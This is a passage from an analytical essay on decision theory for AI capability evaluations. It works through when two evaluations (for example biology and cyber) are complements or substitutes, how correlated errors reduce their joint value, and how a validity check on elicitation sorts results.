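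Some developers will be more certain of their threshold than of their prior. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses this problem for a single medical test. It derives one probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

Similar limits apply to evaluations. With an action threshold of 5%, and ignoring the cost of testing, one evaluation has value for priors between 0.65% and 19%, and two together have value for priors between 0.08% and 52%. The second evaluation adds nothing outside the wider range. It adds value everywhere within that range except at a prior of 2.9%, where a split result gives a probability of exactly 5%.

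### Full substitutes and worthless pairs

A second evaluation that adds nothing to the first cannot be a complement to it. The interaction is the value the second evaluation adds after the first, which is zero here, minus its value alone. Its value alone cannot be negative, so the interaction cannot be positive.

If the interaction is negative, the second evaluation is a full substitute, meaning the first removes all of its value. For example, at a threshold of 16.5%, the second evaluation's value falls from 0.315 to zero. Chen and Waggoner give the simplest case, in which two signals each reveal the answer with certainty.

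If the interaction is zero, the second evaluation has no value even on its own. When both evaluations have the same error rates, the first has no value either, and neither does the pair, as at a loss ratio of 300. The developer can then skip both, unless further evaluations would make the whole set useful. If the two are instead full substitutes with the same error rates, the developer can run whichever is cheaper.

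If the error rates differ, the first evaluation may be valuable while the second is worthless both alone and after the first. Suppose the second raises an alarm on 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Used alone, it moves the probability of danger from 10% to either 14% or 9%. Both are above a threshold of 5%, so it cannot change the decision. Nor can it change the decision after the first evaluation. If the first result is clean, the probability of danger is 2.4%, and an alarm from the second would raise it only to 3.6%. If the first raises an alarm, the probability is 47%, and a clean second result would lower it only to 44%. The first evaluation is still worth 0.43.

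### When the developer can add safeguards

The procedure also works when the developer can release the model with safeguards. The losses used earlier for that option put the thresholds at 1.25% and 20%. With those thresholds, the developer holds the model after two alarms, releases it with safeguards after a split result, and releases it without safeguards after two clean results.

For every 1,000 models, the losses are 9 units after two alarms, 2 × (81 × 0.2 + 16 × 3.2) = 134.8 after split results, and 4 × 19 = 76 after two clean results. The total is about 220 units, compared with 316 after the first evaluation alone, so the second evaluation adds 0.096 units of value per model. Used alone, it would add 0.184, so the two evaluations are substitutes here as well.

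Most of the 0.096 comes from dropping safeguards after two clean results, which a single clean result could not justify. If the developer would keep its safeguards anyway, the value of the second evaluation falls to 0.014, because the evaluation then helps only by letting the developer release a model with safeguards when a clean second result follows an alarm.

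## The theorem that evaluations substitute only across a decision boundary

At a loss ratio of 49, the two evaluations in the running example are complements, and neither can change the decision alone. At a loss ratio of 19, they are substitutes, and either can change the decision alone. The theorem of Shah and colleagues explains part of this pattern, because it rules out substitution whenever the first evaluation cannot change the decision alone. The proof is short and depends on the shape of one curve.

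### The shape of the expected loss

At a loss ratio of 19, the expected losses from holding the model (1 − p) and from releasing it (19p) are both straight lines when plotted against the probability of danger, p. A developer who always picks the better action incurs the lower of the two losses, which forms a curve shaped like a lopsided tent. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to a peak of 0.95 at the decision boundary, p = 5%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 100%.

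Any decision with finitely many actions has a curve like this, with one straight segment for each action that is best at some point along it. With three or more possible states, the segments become flat surfaces. Shah and colleagues work with rewards, which turns the curve upside down but doesn't affect the argument.

We can read the value of an evaluation off the tent. The first evaluation moves p from 10% to either 47% or 2.4%, which average to 10% when weighted by how often each occurs. A straight line between the tent's heights at 2.4% and 47% has a height of 0.47 at p = 10%, and this is the average loss after seeing the result. The tent is 0.90 high there, and the gap of 0.43 is the value of the evaluation. If both posteriors were on the same side of the tent, the line would run along that side and there would be no gap.

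### Two opposing forces

A second curve shows the expected loss at each p for a developer who will run the second evaluation before acting. It never lies above the tent, because more information never worsens the expected outcome. The distance between the curves at any p is the value of the second evaluation there. The interaction is therefore the average change in that distance when the first result comes in. Call the tent T and the lower curve S:

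interaction = [S(p) − average S after the first result] − [T(p) − average T after the first result]

Shah and colleagues call the first bracket the complement force and the second the substitute force. Neither force can be negative because both curves are concave, so a line between two points on either curve never passes above it.

The substitute force is the value of the first evaluation alone, which is also the expected regret from sticking with the original action after seeing the result. In the example, a developer who still held back the 830 models with clean results would lose 810 units, against 380 from releasing them. The difference is 430 units, or the same 0.43 per model as before. If the evaluations are statistically independent, the complement force is the value of the first evaluation to a developer who will have the second one anyway.

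| Action threshold | Complement force | Substitute force | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.533 | 0 | +0.533 |
| 3% | 0.436 | 0.163 | +0.273 |
| 5% | 0.223 | 0.430 | −0.207 |
| 20% | 0.017 | 0.230 | −0.213 |

### Why substitution requires a crossing

Theorem 4 in the paper covers the case where the same action is best after every result of the first evaluation. All the posteriors then lie on one flat side of the tent, so the substitute force is zero. Since the complement force is never negative, the interaction can't be negative either. The evaluations may therefore be complements or have no interaction, but they cannot be substitutes.

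Theorem 6 assumes a negative interaction, so the substitute force must be larger than the complement force and therefore above zero. That is possible only if the tent bends between the posteriors, so at least one of them must lie in a different decision region from the prior. Shah and colleagues call this a converse, but it is the contrapositive of Theorem 4. The actual converse, that every crossing produces substitution, is false. They also state both theorems for correlated sources, and they checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

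The paper's appendix contains a formula that makes the theorem easier to use. In terms of values, it amounts to:

interaction = value of both evaluations − value of one alone − value of the other alone

The formula is symmetric, so each evaluation changes the other's value by the same amount. Yet the paper's conclusion describes the interaction as "generically asymmetric" and suggests that one source may substitute for another that complements it. That cannot happen under the paper's own formula. Only the proportional changes can differ, because the same amount is a larger share of a less valuable evaluation's value.

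Because substitution is symmetric, the theorem has a stronger form: two evaluations can be substitutes only if each could change the decision on its own. A developer who finds that one of them could not has ruled out substitution without examining the other. For example, at a 5% threshold, an evaluation that raises an alarm on 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones cannot change the decision. It may be useless, but another evaluation cannot reduce its value, because its value on its own is already zero.

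### Crossing without substitution

In the 3% row of the table, crossing the decision boundary makes the two evaluations complements. A clean first result is enough to change the decision from hold to release, but the second evaluation is worth more after the first (0.436) than alone (0.163).

The reason is that one clean result only barely justifies release. The developer would be releasing 20 dangerous models in every 1,000, and at a 3% threshold the loss from those 20 uses up most of the gain from releasing the safe ones. With both evaluations, the developer releases only 4 dangerous models. For thresholds between 2.4% and 10%, where the developer would hold the model without any evaluation, the values depend on the loss ratio r as follows:

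- one evaluation alone: 0.81 − 0.02r
- both evaluations: 0.729 − 0.004r
- interaction: 0.036r − 0.891

The interaction is zero at r = 24.75, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.9%. Between 2.4% and 3.9%, either evaluation alone can change the decision, but dangerous releases do so much harm that the second evaluation is worth more after the first than it would be alone. The same happens with alarms at thresholds between 36% and 47%, where a single alarm barely justifies holding the model.

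A developer can therefore use the theorem to rule out substitution but not to establish it. If at least one of the two evaluations could not change the decision on its own, they are not substitutes. If each could, the developer still has to do the full calculation to find out whether they are.

### Earlier definitions

The theorem defines substitutes relative to one particular decision, which economists have not always done. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals substitutes only if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem, and complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every one. They reduce this requirement to a comparison between two constructed signals. By their definition, the two evaluations in the running example are neither substitutes nor complements, because whether each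 makes the other more or less valuable depends on the loss ratio.

Chen and Waggoner object that, for this reason, most pairs of signals would be neither substitutes nor complements. For example, temperature and dew point are complements for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but may be substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress. Their own definition therefore fixes one decision problem and one prior, and Shah and colleagues adopt the same measure of interaction.

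Chen and Waggoner's proof that useful signals are almost never universal substitutes also shows why the older standard is so hard to meet. They construct a decision problem in which no single result changes the best action but some combination does, so the signals have value only together. In the running example, a loss ratio of 49 creates such a problem. Universal complements do exist, such as two independent coin flips when the question is whether they match and neither coin is too heavily weighted. Capability evaluations are unlikely to behave like this, because an alarm from one normally points toward danger whatever the other's result.

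Their other objection is that a signal may have parts that behave differently. In their example, a person predicts two coin flips and earns a point for each correct answer. There are two signals, and each reveals the first flip and contains half of a code for the second. Neither half of the code is useful without the other. One signal alone is worth half a point, because it replaces a guess about the first flip with certainty. Both together are worth a full point, which is twice the value of one, so the interaction is zero even though the signals duplicate each other on the first flip and reveal the second only in combination. A developer considering a large outside evaluation could run into the same problem and should value its components separately before paying for all of them.

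*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) uses "complementary" in a different sense, for sources whose results are never combined. The decision-maker learns what the decision is and then picks one source.

### Biology and cyber evaluations together

A developer usually has more than one danger to consider. Shah and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three states and three actions, which they label only with letters. To read it as a release decision, suppose a model is dangerous in biology, dangerous in cyber or dangerous in neither, and the developer can add biology safeguards, add cyber safeguards or release the model without either. The paper's rewards, where higher is better, are then:

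| | Dangerous in biology | Dangerous in cyber | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add biology safeguards | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Add cyber safeguards | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Release without either | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Only differences within a column affect the choice, so the 12s do not mean that a dangerous model is better than a safe one. The biology evaluation raises an alarm on 75% of models that are dangerous in biology and 25% of all others. The cyber evaluation has the same alarm rates for cyber danger, and the two evaluations are statistically independent.

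The paper values this pair at three sets of beliefs.

| Chance of biology, cyber, neither | Biology evaluation alone | Cyber evaluation alone | Cyber after biology | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 3/44 | 15/176 | +3/176 |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 11/16 | 1/16 | 9/64 | +5/64 |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 5/2 | 5/2 | 3/32 | −77/32 |

In the top row, the biology evaluation is worth nothing alone because the developer should release the model without safeguards whatever the result. But it raises the average value of the cyber evaluation from 0.068 to 0.085. About 70% of the time the biology result is clean, which leaves cyber as the main worry and makes a cyber alarm a stronger reason to add cyber safeguards. The cyber evaluation is worth 0.121 after a clean biology result and nothing after a biology alarm.

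In the middle row, a biology alarm is enough to justify biology safeguards, and a cyber alarm is enough to justify cyber safeguards. Both evaluations cross a decision boundary, yet they are still complements. Running the biology evaluation as well raises the cyber evaluation's value from 0.063 to 0.141. By symmetry, the biology evaluation gains the same 0.078, which is only about 11% of its value alone.

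In the bottom row, the model is probably dangerous, and the developer mainly needs to know which safeguards to add. Either evaluation is fairly good for deciding this, since a clean biology result means the danger is likely cyber. Once the developer has the biology result, the cyber evaluation loses more than 96% of its value. It helps only when both results are clean, and releasing without safeguards is therefore best. Two evaluations of *different* dangers can thus be close substitutes when the developer must choose which danger to guard against.

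Shah and colleagues also examine the range between these cases by starting from the beliefs in the middle row and raising the chance of biological danger while keeping the chance of cyber danger at 1/6. The evaluations become substitutes when the chance of biological danger reaches about 35%, shortly before the decision boundary at 36.7%. Based on the paper's numbers, once that chance exceeds about 34%, a clean cyber result is enough by itself to make biology safeguards the best choice, so the cyber evaluation begins to inform the same decision as the biology evaluation.

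### Do different boundaries mean complements?

From examples like these, Shah and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that sources are substitutes when they resolve the same decision boundary and complements when they resolve different ones. They acknowledge that a precise criterion is still missing, but they offer the rule as practical advice for choosing the next test and cite Theorem 4 in support. The theorem does not support the rule, because it applies only when the first source crosses no boundary.

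The rule fails in both directions. The running example has only one boundary, between holding and releasing, and at a 3% threshold both evaluations cross it but are complements. In the paper's three-state example, evaluations that cross different boundaries can be substitutes. This happens when the chances of biological danger, cyber danger and neither are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, a case the paper does not discuss. The developer should then release without safeguards unless an evaluation raises an alarm. A biology alarm leads only to biology safeguards, and a cyber alarm only to cyber safeguards. Each evaluation is worth 0.75 alone, but the cyber evaluation is worth 0.656 after the biology evaluation, an interaction of −0.094. They are substitutes because the developer can add only one set of safeguards. If the biology evaluation has already raised an alarm, a cyber alarm makes the two sets equally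 good and gives no reason to switch.

It is more useful to ask whether the findings lead to one shared action or to separate ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having each of two independent hazards, and a perfect test exists for each. The developer can only hold or release the model. Holding now has a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and releasing has a fixed loss for each hazard present.

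| Loss per hazard | One test alone | What the other test adds | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.63 | +0.45 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.81 | +0.81 |

With a loss of 19 per hazard, the developer should hold the model unless it has ruled out both hazards. Ruling out only one still leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 from release, which is more than the loss from holding. One test alone is therefore useless, but two tests allow release 81% of the time. With a loss of 4 per hazard, the developer would release the model without any tests, and each test is useful because it can stop a bad release. The tests' benefits overlap slightly in this case, because a model with both hazards only needs to be stopped once. The tests change from substitutes to complements as the loss per hazard rises past 5.5.

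Suppose the developer can instead add a separate safeguard for each hazard. Each safeguard incurs a loss of 0.5 but removes the whole loss from its hazard. At a loss of 19 per hazard, the developer would add both safeguards without testing, for a total loss of 1. A test for one hazard lets the developer skip that hazard's safeguard 90% of the time, which reduces the expected loss by 0.45. This reduction is the same whether or not the developer tests for the other hazard, so the interaction is zero.

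Zero interaction requires the hazards to be independent and the losses to be additive. Real hazards may not be independent, since a generally more capable model is likely to be better at both biology and hacking. The losses may not be additive either. If an alarming cyber result leads the developer to hold the model back entirely, a biology evaluation adds nothing to that release decision, because there is no release for biology safeguards to protect. But where each danger has its own safeguards, as in much of the companies' safety frameworks, a good cyber evaluation gives little reason to skip a biology one.

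### When the actions are not a short list

The theorem depends on the flat sides of the tent, which exist only when the developer has a finite number of actions. Suppose instead that the developer can set a filter's strictness anywhere from 0, which is ideal for a safe model, to 1, which is ideal for a dangerous one, and that the loss is the square of the distance from the ideal setting. The best strictness is then equal to the probability of danger p, and the expected loss is p(1 − p), a rounded curve with no decision boundaries.

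In the running example, the first evaluation lowers this loss from 0.090 to 0.062, and the second lowers it to 0.039. The second lowers the loss by 0.023 after the first but by 0.028 alone, so the two are substitutes. This happens even though beliefs cross no decision boundary, because even small changes in belief shift the best setting slightly.

A small amount of information is worthless to someone well inside a decision region. De Lara and Gossner show that its value is proportional to how far it moves beliefs for someone exactly at a boundary, and to the square of that distance for someone who can adjust an action smoothly. In the second case, information that moves beliefs half as far is worth a quarter as much.

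A developer can use the theorem when choosing whether to hold a model, release it, or release it with a standard set of safeguards. A developer tuning those safeguards in fine steps has so many decision boundaries that nearly every evaluation result crosses one, so it should calculate the interaction directly.

### When beliefs do not average out

The proof also assumes that the possible posteriors average to the prior. This is always true of someone who applies the likelihood ratios correctly, but people often do not. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who only partly trust their source and finds that their average posterior can differ from the prior in three ways. It can shift toward one particular answer, be more extreme than an already strong prior, or be closer to the middle than a strong prior. In any of these cases, the substitute force need not vanish when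 no result crosses a boundary.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) measured such errors directly. In the simplest part of their experiment, they gave 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than about 60% of the time and too weakly to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When people could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

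Both results in the running example are strong signals. A clean result should divide the odds of danger by 4.5, but people would divide them by only about 3.3, according to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data. The participants started from even odds, so applying the curve to a prior of 10% is an extrapolation. If it holds, a clean result would lower the developer's probability of danger to 3.2% instead of 2.4%. With a threshold of 3%, the developer would still hold the model after a clean result, and an evaluation that should be worth 0.163 would be worth nothing.

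Overreacting to an evaluation's result can make the evaluation worse than useless. A clean result from the weak evaluation, which raises an alarm on 30% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, should lower the probability of danger from 10% to 8.9%. If the action threshold is 8.5%, the developer should still hold the model. A developer who treats the result as twice as strong as it is will arrive at 7.8% and release the model, which raises the average loss by about 0.03 per model. Developers can avoid this mistake by calculating the posterior from the evaluation's estimated error rates, instead of asking experts how worried the result makes them, as long as the estimates are good.

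## What correlated results do to the theorem

The two evaluations in the running example have so far been statistically independent. Real evaluations may share prompts, tools or scoring, which makes a dangerous model that passes the first more likely to pass the second. Shah and colleagues correctly write that their theorems hold for sources with any correlation, but when sources are correlated, the quantity in the theorems is no longer the true interaction between them. With a corrected definition, the main conclusion still holds, but some of the advice that seems to follow from it does not.

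### What the published formula measures

Shah and colleagues value the second evaluation by updating the probability of danger on the first result and then calculating what the second is worth at the new probability. They use the second evaluation's stand-alone error rates in this calculation, so in the running example they assume that it raises an alarm on 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, whatever the first result was. This is true only if the two evaluations are independent.

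Suppose the second evaluation is an exact copy of the first and always returns the same result. At a loss ratio of 49, the formula still gives an interaction of +0.533, the same as for an independent evaluation. That figure depends on the copy catching 80% of the dangerous models that passed the first evaluation, but the copy will catch none of them, so it adds nothing.

The paper partly concedes this in its limitations section, which explains that the formula captures the real interaction only under independence. The computer-checked proofs do not settle the matter, because they show that the theorem follows from the definition, not that the definition measures what a developer wants to know. Chen and Waggoner avoid the problem by starting from a joint prior over the event and all the signals, so the value of a pair of signals already reflects any correlation.

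### A version that holds for any correlation

The repair is to work out the value of both evaluations from the probabilities of each pair of results, as in the four-step procedure, and then define:

true interaction = (value of both − value of the second alone) − value of the first alone

The part in parentheses is the value the first evaluation adds for a developer who will have the second one anyway. It cannot be negative for a developer who updates correctly, because that developer could ignore the first result. The true interaction can therefore be negative only if the first evaluation has value on its own, meaning that at least one of its results changes the best action. By symmetry, the same must be true of the second.

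This argument does not depend on correlation, so the earlier conclusion that two evaluations can be substitutes only if each could change the decision on its own holds however many errors they share. The definition rearranges the symmetric formula in Shah and colleagues' appendix. They derive the formula for independent sources, but it also works for correlated ones if the term for the pair uses the actual joint probabilities.

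The argument also limits how strong substitution can be. Since the part in parentheses is at least zero, the interaction cannot be lower than minus the value of either evaluation alone. The interaction reaches this limit when the second evaluation is a copy of a useful first one. At a loss ratio of 19, each is worth 0.43 alone and the interaction is −0.43.

All of this assumes the developer knows how the errors are correlated. A developer that wrongly treats correlated results as independent can be worse off with the second result than without it.

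### How shared errors change the counts

From here on, r stands for the error correlation instead of the loss ratio. It is 0 if the evaluations are independent and 1 if they always agree. Two independent evaluations both miss a dangerous model with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Correlation raises this to 0.04 + 0.16r, where 0.16 is the variance of a single result among dangerous models (0.8 × 0.2). Among safe models, the probability of two clean results rises from 0.81 to 0.81 + 0.09r. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* calculates the probabilities for two dependent medical tests in the same way, adding a covariance term when the tests agree and subtracting it when they disagree.

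For every 1,000 models, the counts are then:

| Results | Dangerous | Safe | Share dangerous, r = 0 | Share dangerous, r = 0.5 | Share dangerous, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 64 + 16r | 9 + 81r | 88% | 59% | 47% |
| Alarm, then clean | 16(1 − r) | 81(1 − r) | 16.5% | 16.5% | Never happens |
| Clean, then alarm | 16(1 − r) | 81(1 − r) | 16.5% | 16.5% | Never happens |
| Two clean results | 4 + 16r | 729 + 81r | 0.55% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

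A split result is equally strong evidence at any correlation r below 1, but as r rises, split results become rarer and agreement gives the developer less information.

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two medical tests are positively dependent, the second catches a smaller share of the cases the first missed. At r = 0.5, the second evaluation still catches 80% of dangerous models overall, but only 40% of those that passed the first. Its false alarm rate among safe models that passed the first also halves, from 10% to 5%, so an alarm still multiplies the odds of danger by 8. But a second clean result divides the odds by only about 1.6, compared with 4.5 if the evaluations were independent.

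### What the second evaluation adds at each correlation

At a loss ratio of 19, the developer releases a model that passes the first evaluation unless the second raises an alarm, so the second evaluation stops 16(1 − r) dangerous models per 1,000 and holds back 81(1 − r) safe ones. Its net value is therefore 0.223(1 − r). At r = 0.5, it is worth about $11 million, down from $22 million in the earlier calculation. The interaction is −0.207 − 0.223r, so the evaluations are substitutes at r = 0 and become closer substitutes as r rises.

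At a loss ratio of 30, the sign of the interaction between the two evaluations depends on their correlation, r. One evaluation is worth 0.21 alone, and the second adds 0.399(1 − r), so the interaction is the difference, 0.189 − 0.399r. The evaluations are complements when r is below 0.47 and substitutes when it is above. The published formula gives +0.189 for every r, so under it the evaluations would count as complements even when they are near copies.

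At a loss ratio of 49, the developer releases a model only after two clean results. It therefore releases 729 + 81r safe models and 4 + 16r dangerous ones, and the second evaluation adds a value of 0.533 − 0.703r, which reaches zero at r = 0.76. Above that, even two clean results leave the probability of danger above the 2% threshold, and the developer should hold every model.

| Loss ratio | One evaluation alone | Second adds, r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1 |
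|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, one evaluation can already change the decision, and the value of the second falls in proportion to r. In the last two, only the two results together can change it, and the value of the second evaluation falls faster. At a loss ratio of 100, the second evaluation has no value once r passes 0.22. The pair is useful only because both evaluations rarely miss the same dangerous model. Independent evaluations do so for 4 models in every 1,000, but a correlation of 0.25 doubles that to 8. A cautious developer that relies on several clean results together therefore has the most reason to find out whether its evaluations share errors.

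The same thing happens when the developer can add safeguards. With the earlier losses for that option, an independent second evaluation adds 0.096, mostly because two clean results justify releasing the model without safeguards. At r = 0.35, two clean results leave a 1.25% probability of danger, which is exactly the threshold for dropping the safeguards. The second evaluation then adds only 0.009, all of it from cases where a clean second result follows an alarm.

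### Complements that add nothing

When the loss ratio is 49 and the correlation is above 0.76, neither evaluation can change the decision alone. The theorem therefore rules out substitution, but the interaction between the evaluations is zero. Shah and colleagues nevertheless describe sources in such cases as guaranteed to "complement each other." Under that wording, a copy of an indecisive evaluation complements the original, even though the copy adds nothing and no result crosses a decision boundary.

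The paper's rule of thumb about different boundaries has the same gap, because the rule is only that the second source will "retain or increase" its value. That holds even if the value was zero and stays zero. A second independent evaluation can also be worth nothing, as it is at a loss ratio of 300, but correlation can make one worthless even when the two evaluations' separate error rates suggest that the pair is useful. Correlation leaves those error rates unchanged, so the problem would show up only in the joint results.

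### Which errors the evaluations share

A single r assumes that missed dangers and false alarms are equally correlated. They need not be, and they have opposite effects. Let m be the correlation among dangerous models, which measures shared misses, and f the correlation among safe models, which measures shared false alarms. At a loss ratio of 19, the second evaluation adds:

0.223 − 0.304m + 0.081f

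This holds as long as the total is not negative. Shared misses lower the second evaluation's value because it catches fewer of the dangerous models that passed the first. Shared false alarms raise its value because it stops fewer of the safe models that the first cleared. If the two evaluations share all their false alarms and none of their misses, the second adds 0.304, more than an independent evaluation would.

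If the two evaluations share only misses, the value of the second falls to zero at m = 0.73. At that point, a model with a split result has exactly a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the developer loses nothing by following the first evaluation alone. Above m = 0.73, split results point toward safety, and the second evaluation becomes useful again because the developer can release models that failed the first but passed the second. At m = 1, the evaluations always agree about dangerous models, so any disagreement proves that the model is safe, and the second evaluation is worth 0.081.

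Negative correlation means that one evaluation is more likely to be right when the other is wrong. As *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes, this raises the share of true cases caught by acting when either test is positive, but the tests' error rates limit how negative the correlation can be. If r is the same among dangerous and safe models, it cannot be lower than −0.11 in the running example. At that value, the evaluations never both raise a false alarm on the same safe model, and the second evaluation adds 0.25 instead of 0.22 at a loss ratio of 19, and 0.61 instead of 0.53 at a loss ratio of 49.

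Dangers can also be correlated, even when the evaluations' errors are not. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the sum of a model's biological and cyber risks. Each risk has a variance of 1, the correlation between them is c, and a separate evaluation measures each one exactly. Either evaluation alone reduces the variance of the total by (1 + c)², and the other then reduces it by a further 1 − c². At c = 0.5, the second evaluation removes 2.25 alone but only 0.75 after the first, so the two are substitutes. At c = −0.5, it removes 0.25 alone and 0.75 after the first, so they are complements. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) studies a general version of this problem and gives conditions on the prior under which sources are substitutes or complements.

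### More than two evaluations

A developer might hope to make up for shared errors by running more evaluations. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed this for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If n sources are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

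independent sources. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), restate the formula and explain that it comes from matching error variances. The average of n correlated estimates has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. The average of k independent estimates has a variance of 1/k times that of a single one, and setting the two equal gives the formula. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

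| Error correlation | Worth of 2 sources | Worth of 5 sources | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler call these limits "remarkably low." Even at a correlation of 0.1, which many people would treat as negligible, a thousand sources are worth fewer than ten independent ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, points out that readers cannot see this when a report mainly gives the number of positive cases. The same would be true of a system card that listed ten clean evaluations without information on how they were related.

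Correlation can reduce the value of a second source so much that a less accurate but less correlated one is the better choice. Broomell and Budescu cite work by Robin Hogarth showing that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate ones. In the running example at a loss ratio of 19, a second evaluation that catches 80% of dangerous models adds 0.11 if its error correlation with the first is 0.5. An independent evaluation with the same false alarm rate adds 0.15, even though it catches only 60%.

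The formula describes the precision of an average, so it cannot give the value of a set of alarms and clean results. At a loss ratio of 100 and a correlation of 0.25, the formula counts two evaluations as 1.6 independent ones, but they have no value for the decision. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about majority votes. In its example, all voters copy one common vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently. Every pair of votes then has correlation r, which limits the effective number of voters but not how sharply the majority responds to the evidence.

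The same setup applies to a release decision. Suppose that half the time a common flaw makes all evaluations of a model return the same result, and that otherwise they err independently. With an unlimited number of evaluations, the developer learns the truth if the errors are independent, but learns no more than it would from one evaluation if the flaw is present.

At a loss ratio of 19, the whole set halves the 0.47 loss that remains after a single evaluation. This makes the set worth 0.665, slightly more than the 0.653 from two independent evaluations, the limit the formula would suggest. At a loss ratio of 49, the set is worth 0.45, less than the 0.533 from two independent evaluations. A perfect test would be worth 0.90 in both cases, so the shared flaw removes a large part of the possible value however many evaluations the developer runs.

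### When the developer does not know the correlation

All these figures require an estimate of r. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, ask what a decision-maker should do without one. They assume the decision-maker knows each source's error rates but nothing about how the errors are related, and wants the best outcome it can guarantee whatever the correlation. With two states and two actions, such as a dangerous or safe model and a choice between holding and releasing it, the decision-maker should use the single best source and ignore the rest.

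The running example shows why a second result can hurt such a developer. At a loss ratio of 19, one evaluation leaves a loss of 470 units per 1,000 models. Holding a model when either evaluation raises an alarm cuts the loss to 247 if the two are independent. But if both miss the same 20 dangerous models and never raise a false alarm on the same safe one, the developer holds back 180 safe models and still releases those 20 dangerous ones, for a loss of 560.

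At a loss ratio of 49, the best single evaluation is worth nothing. A developer that plans for the worst correlation should therefore hold every model, and a second evaluation gives it no guaranteed improvement. Planning for the worst correlation is a very demanding standard, and a developer that could show r was no higher than 0.5 would be sure of at least 0.18 from the pair. Evidence about the correlation may therefore be worth more to a cautious developer than another evaluation.

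A second evaluation can help when the developer has more than two actions. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with two states, the best worst-case strategy uses at most one fewer source than there are actions. In their example, cough is the better guide to whether a patient should get a Covid treatment, and fever is the better guide for a flu treatment. Basing each treatment on its better symptom guarantees a payoff of 17, while basing both on a single symptom guarantees 15.

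A developer deciding whether to hold a model, release it with safeguards or release it without them makes two comparisons, one at each threshold. The developer could use an evaluation that rarely misses a dangerous model to decide whether to drop safeguards, and one that rarely raises a false alarm to decide whether to hold the model. Two evaluations with identical error rates would still be no better than one under this standard, because neither is better at either comparison.

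### When dependence makes two results more useful

A second result can add information even when its errors are positively correlated with the first's. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) shows that Clemen and Winkler's general formula, which allows sources to differ in accuracy, gives "bizarre results" when errors are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose one estimate is off by some unknown amount and another is always off by twice that amount in the same direction. The errors are perfectly correlated, but a developer who knows this relationship can get the exact answer by doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second.

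Börgers and colleagues give an example from war. An enemy's coded messages are useless without the code, and the code is useless without messages, but having both may be very valuable. Their formal version works like the earlier example, in which two coins are flipped and the question is whether they match. Either signal alone leaves the odds unchanged, so all the information is in how the two are related. *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021) uses an almost identical construction to show why its result on substitutes requires conditional independence.

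With two states and two possible results per signal, Börgers and colleagues link complementarity in every decision problem to what might be called meaning reversal, where some result of one signal can be evidence for or against a state, depending on the other signal. They borrow an example from James Dow and Gary Gorton in which one analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer is leaving to start a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's technology is likely to work. The departure is bad news for the company if the technology is likely to work, but good news if it is likely to fail, because the competitor will fail too and the company will not waste more money on the project. With more than two states, reversal does not guarantee that signals are complements.

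A complete reversal is unlikely between two ordinary capability evaluations, but a milder one is plausible when the second piece of evidence is about the first evaluation rather than about how dangerous the model is.

### A validity check

An evaluation can return a clean result because the model is safe or because the evaluators failed to elicit what it can do. Elicitation includes finding good prompts and giving the model suitable tools. Evaluators can use a validity check to test whether elicitation worked, for example by looking through the transcripts for refusals and broken tools, or by including harmless tasks of similar difficulty that the model is known to be capable of.

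Suppose every miss in the running example comes from failed elicitation. It fails for 20% of models, whether they are dangerous or safe, and a failed evaluation always returns a clean result. When elicitation works, the evaluation catches every dangerous model and raises an alarm on 12.5% of safe ones. The overall rates are then still 80% and 10%. A validity check that is always right would sort the models as follows:

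| Elicitation | Evaluation result | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | Alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Worked | Clean | 0 | 630 | 0% |
| Failed | Clean | 20 | 180 | 10% |

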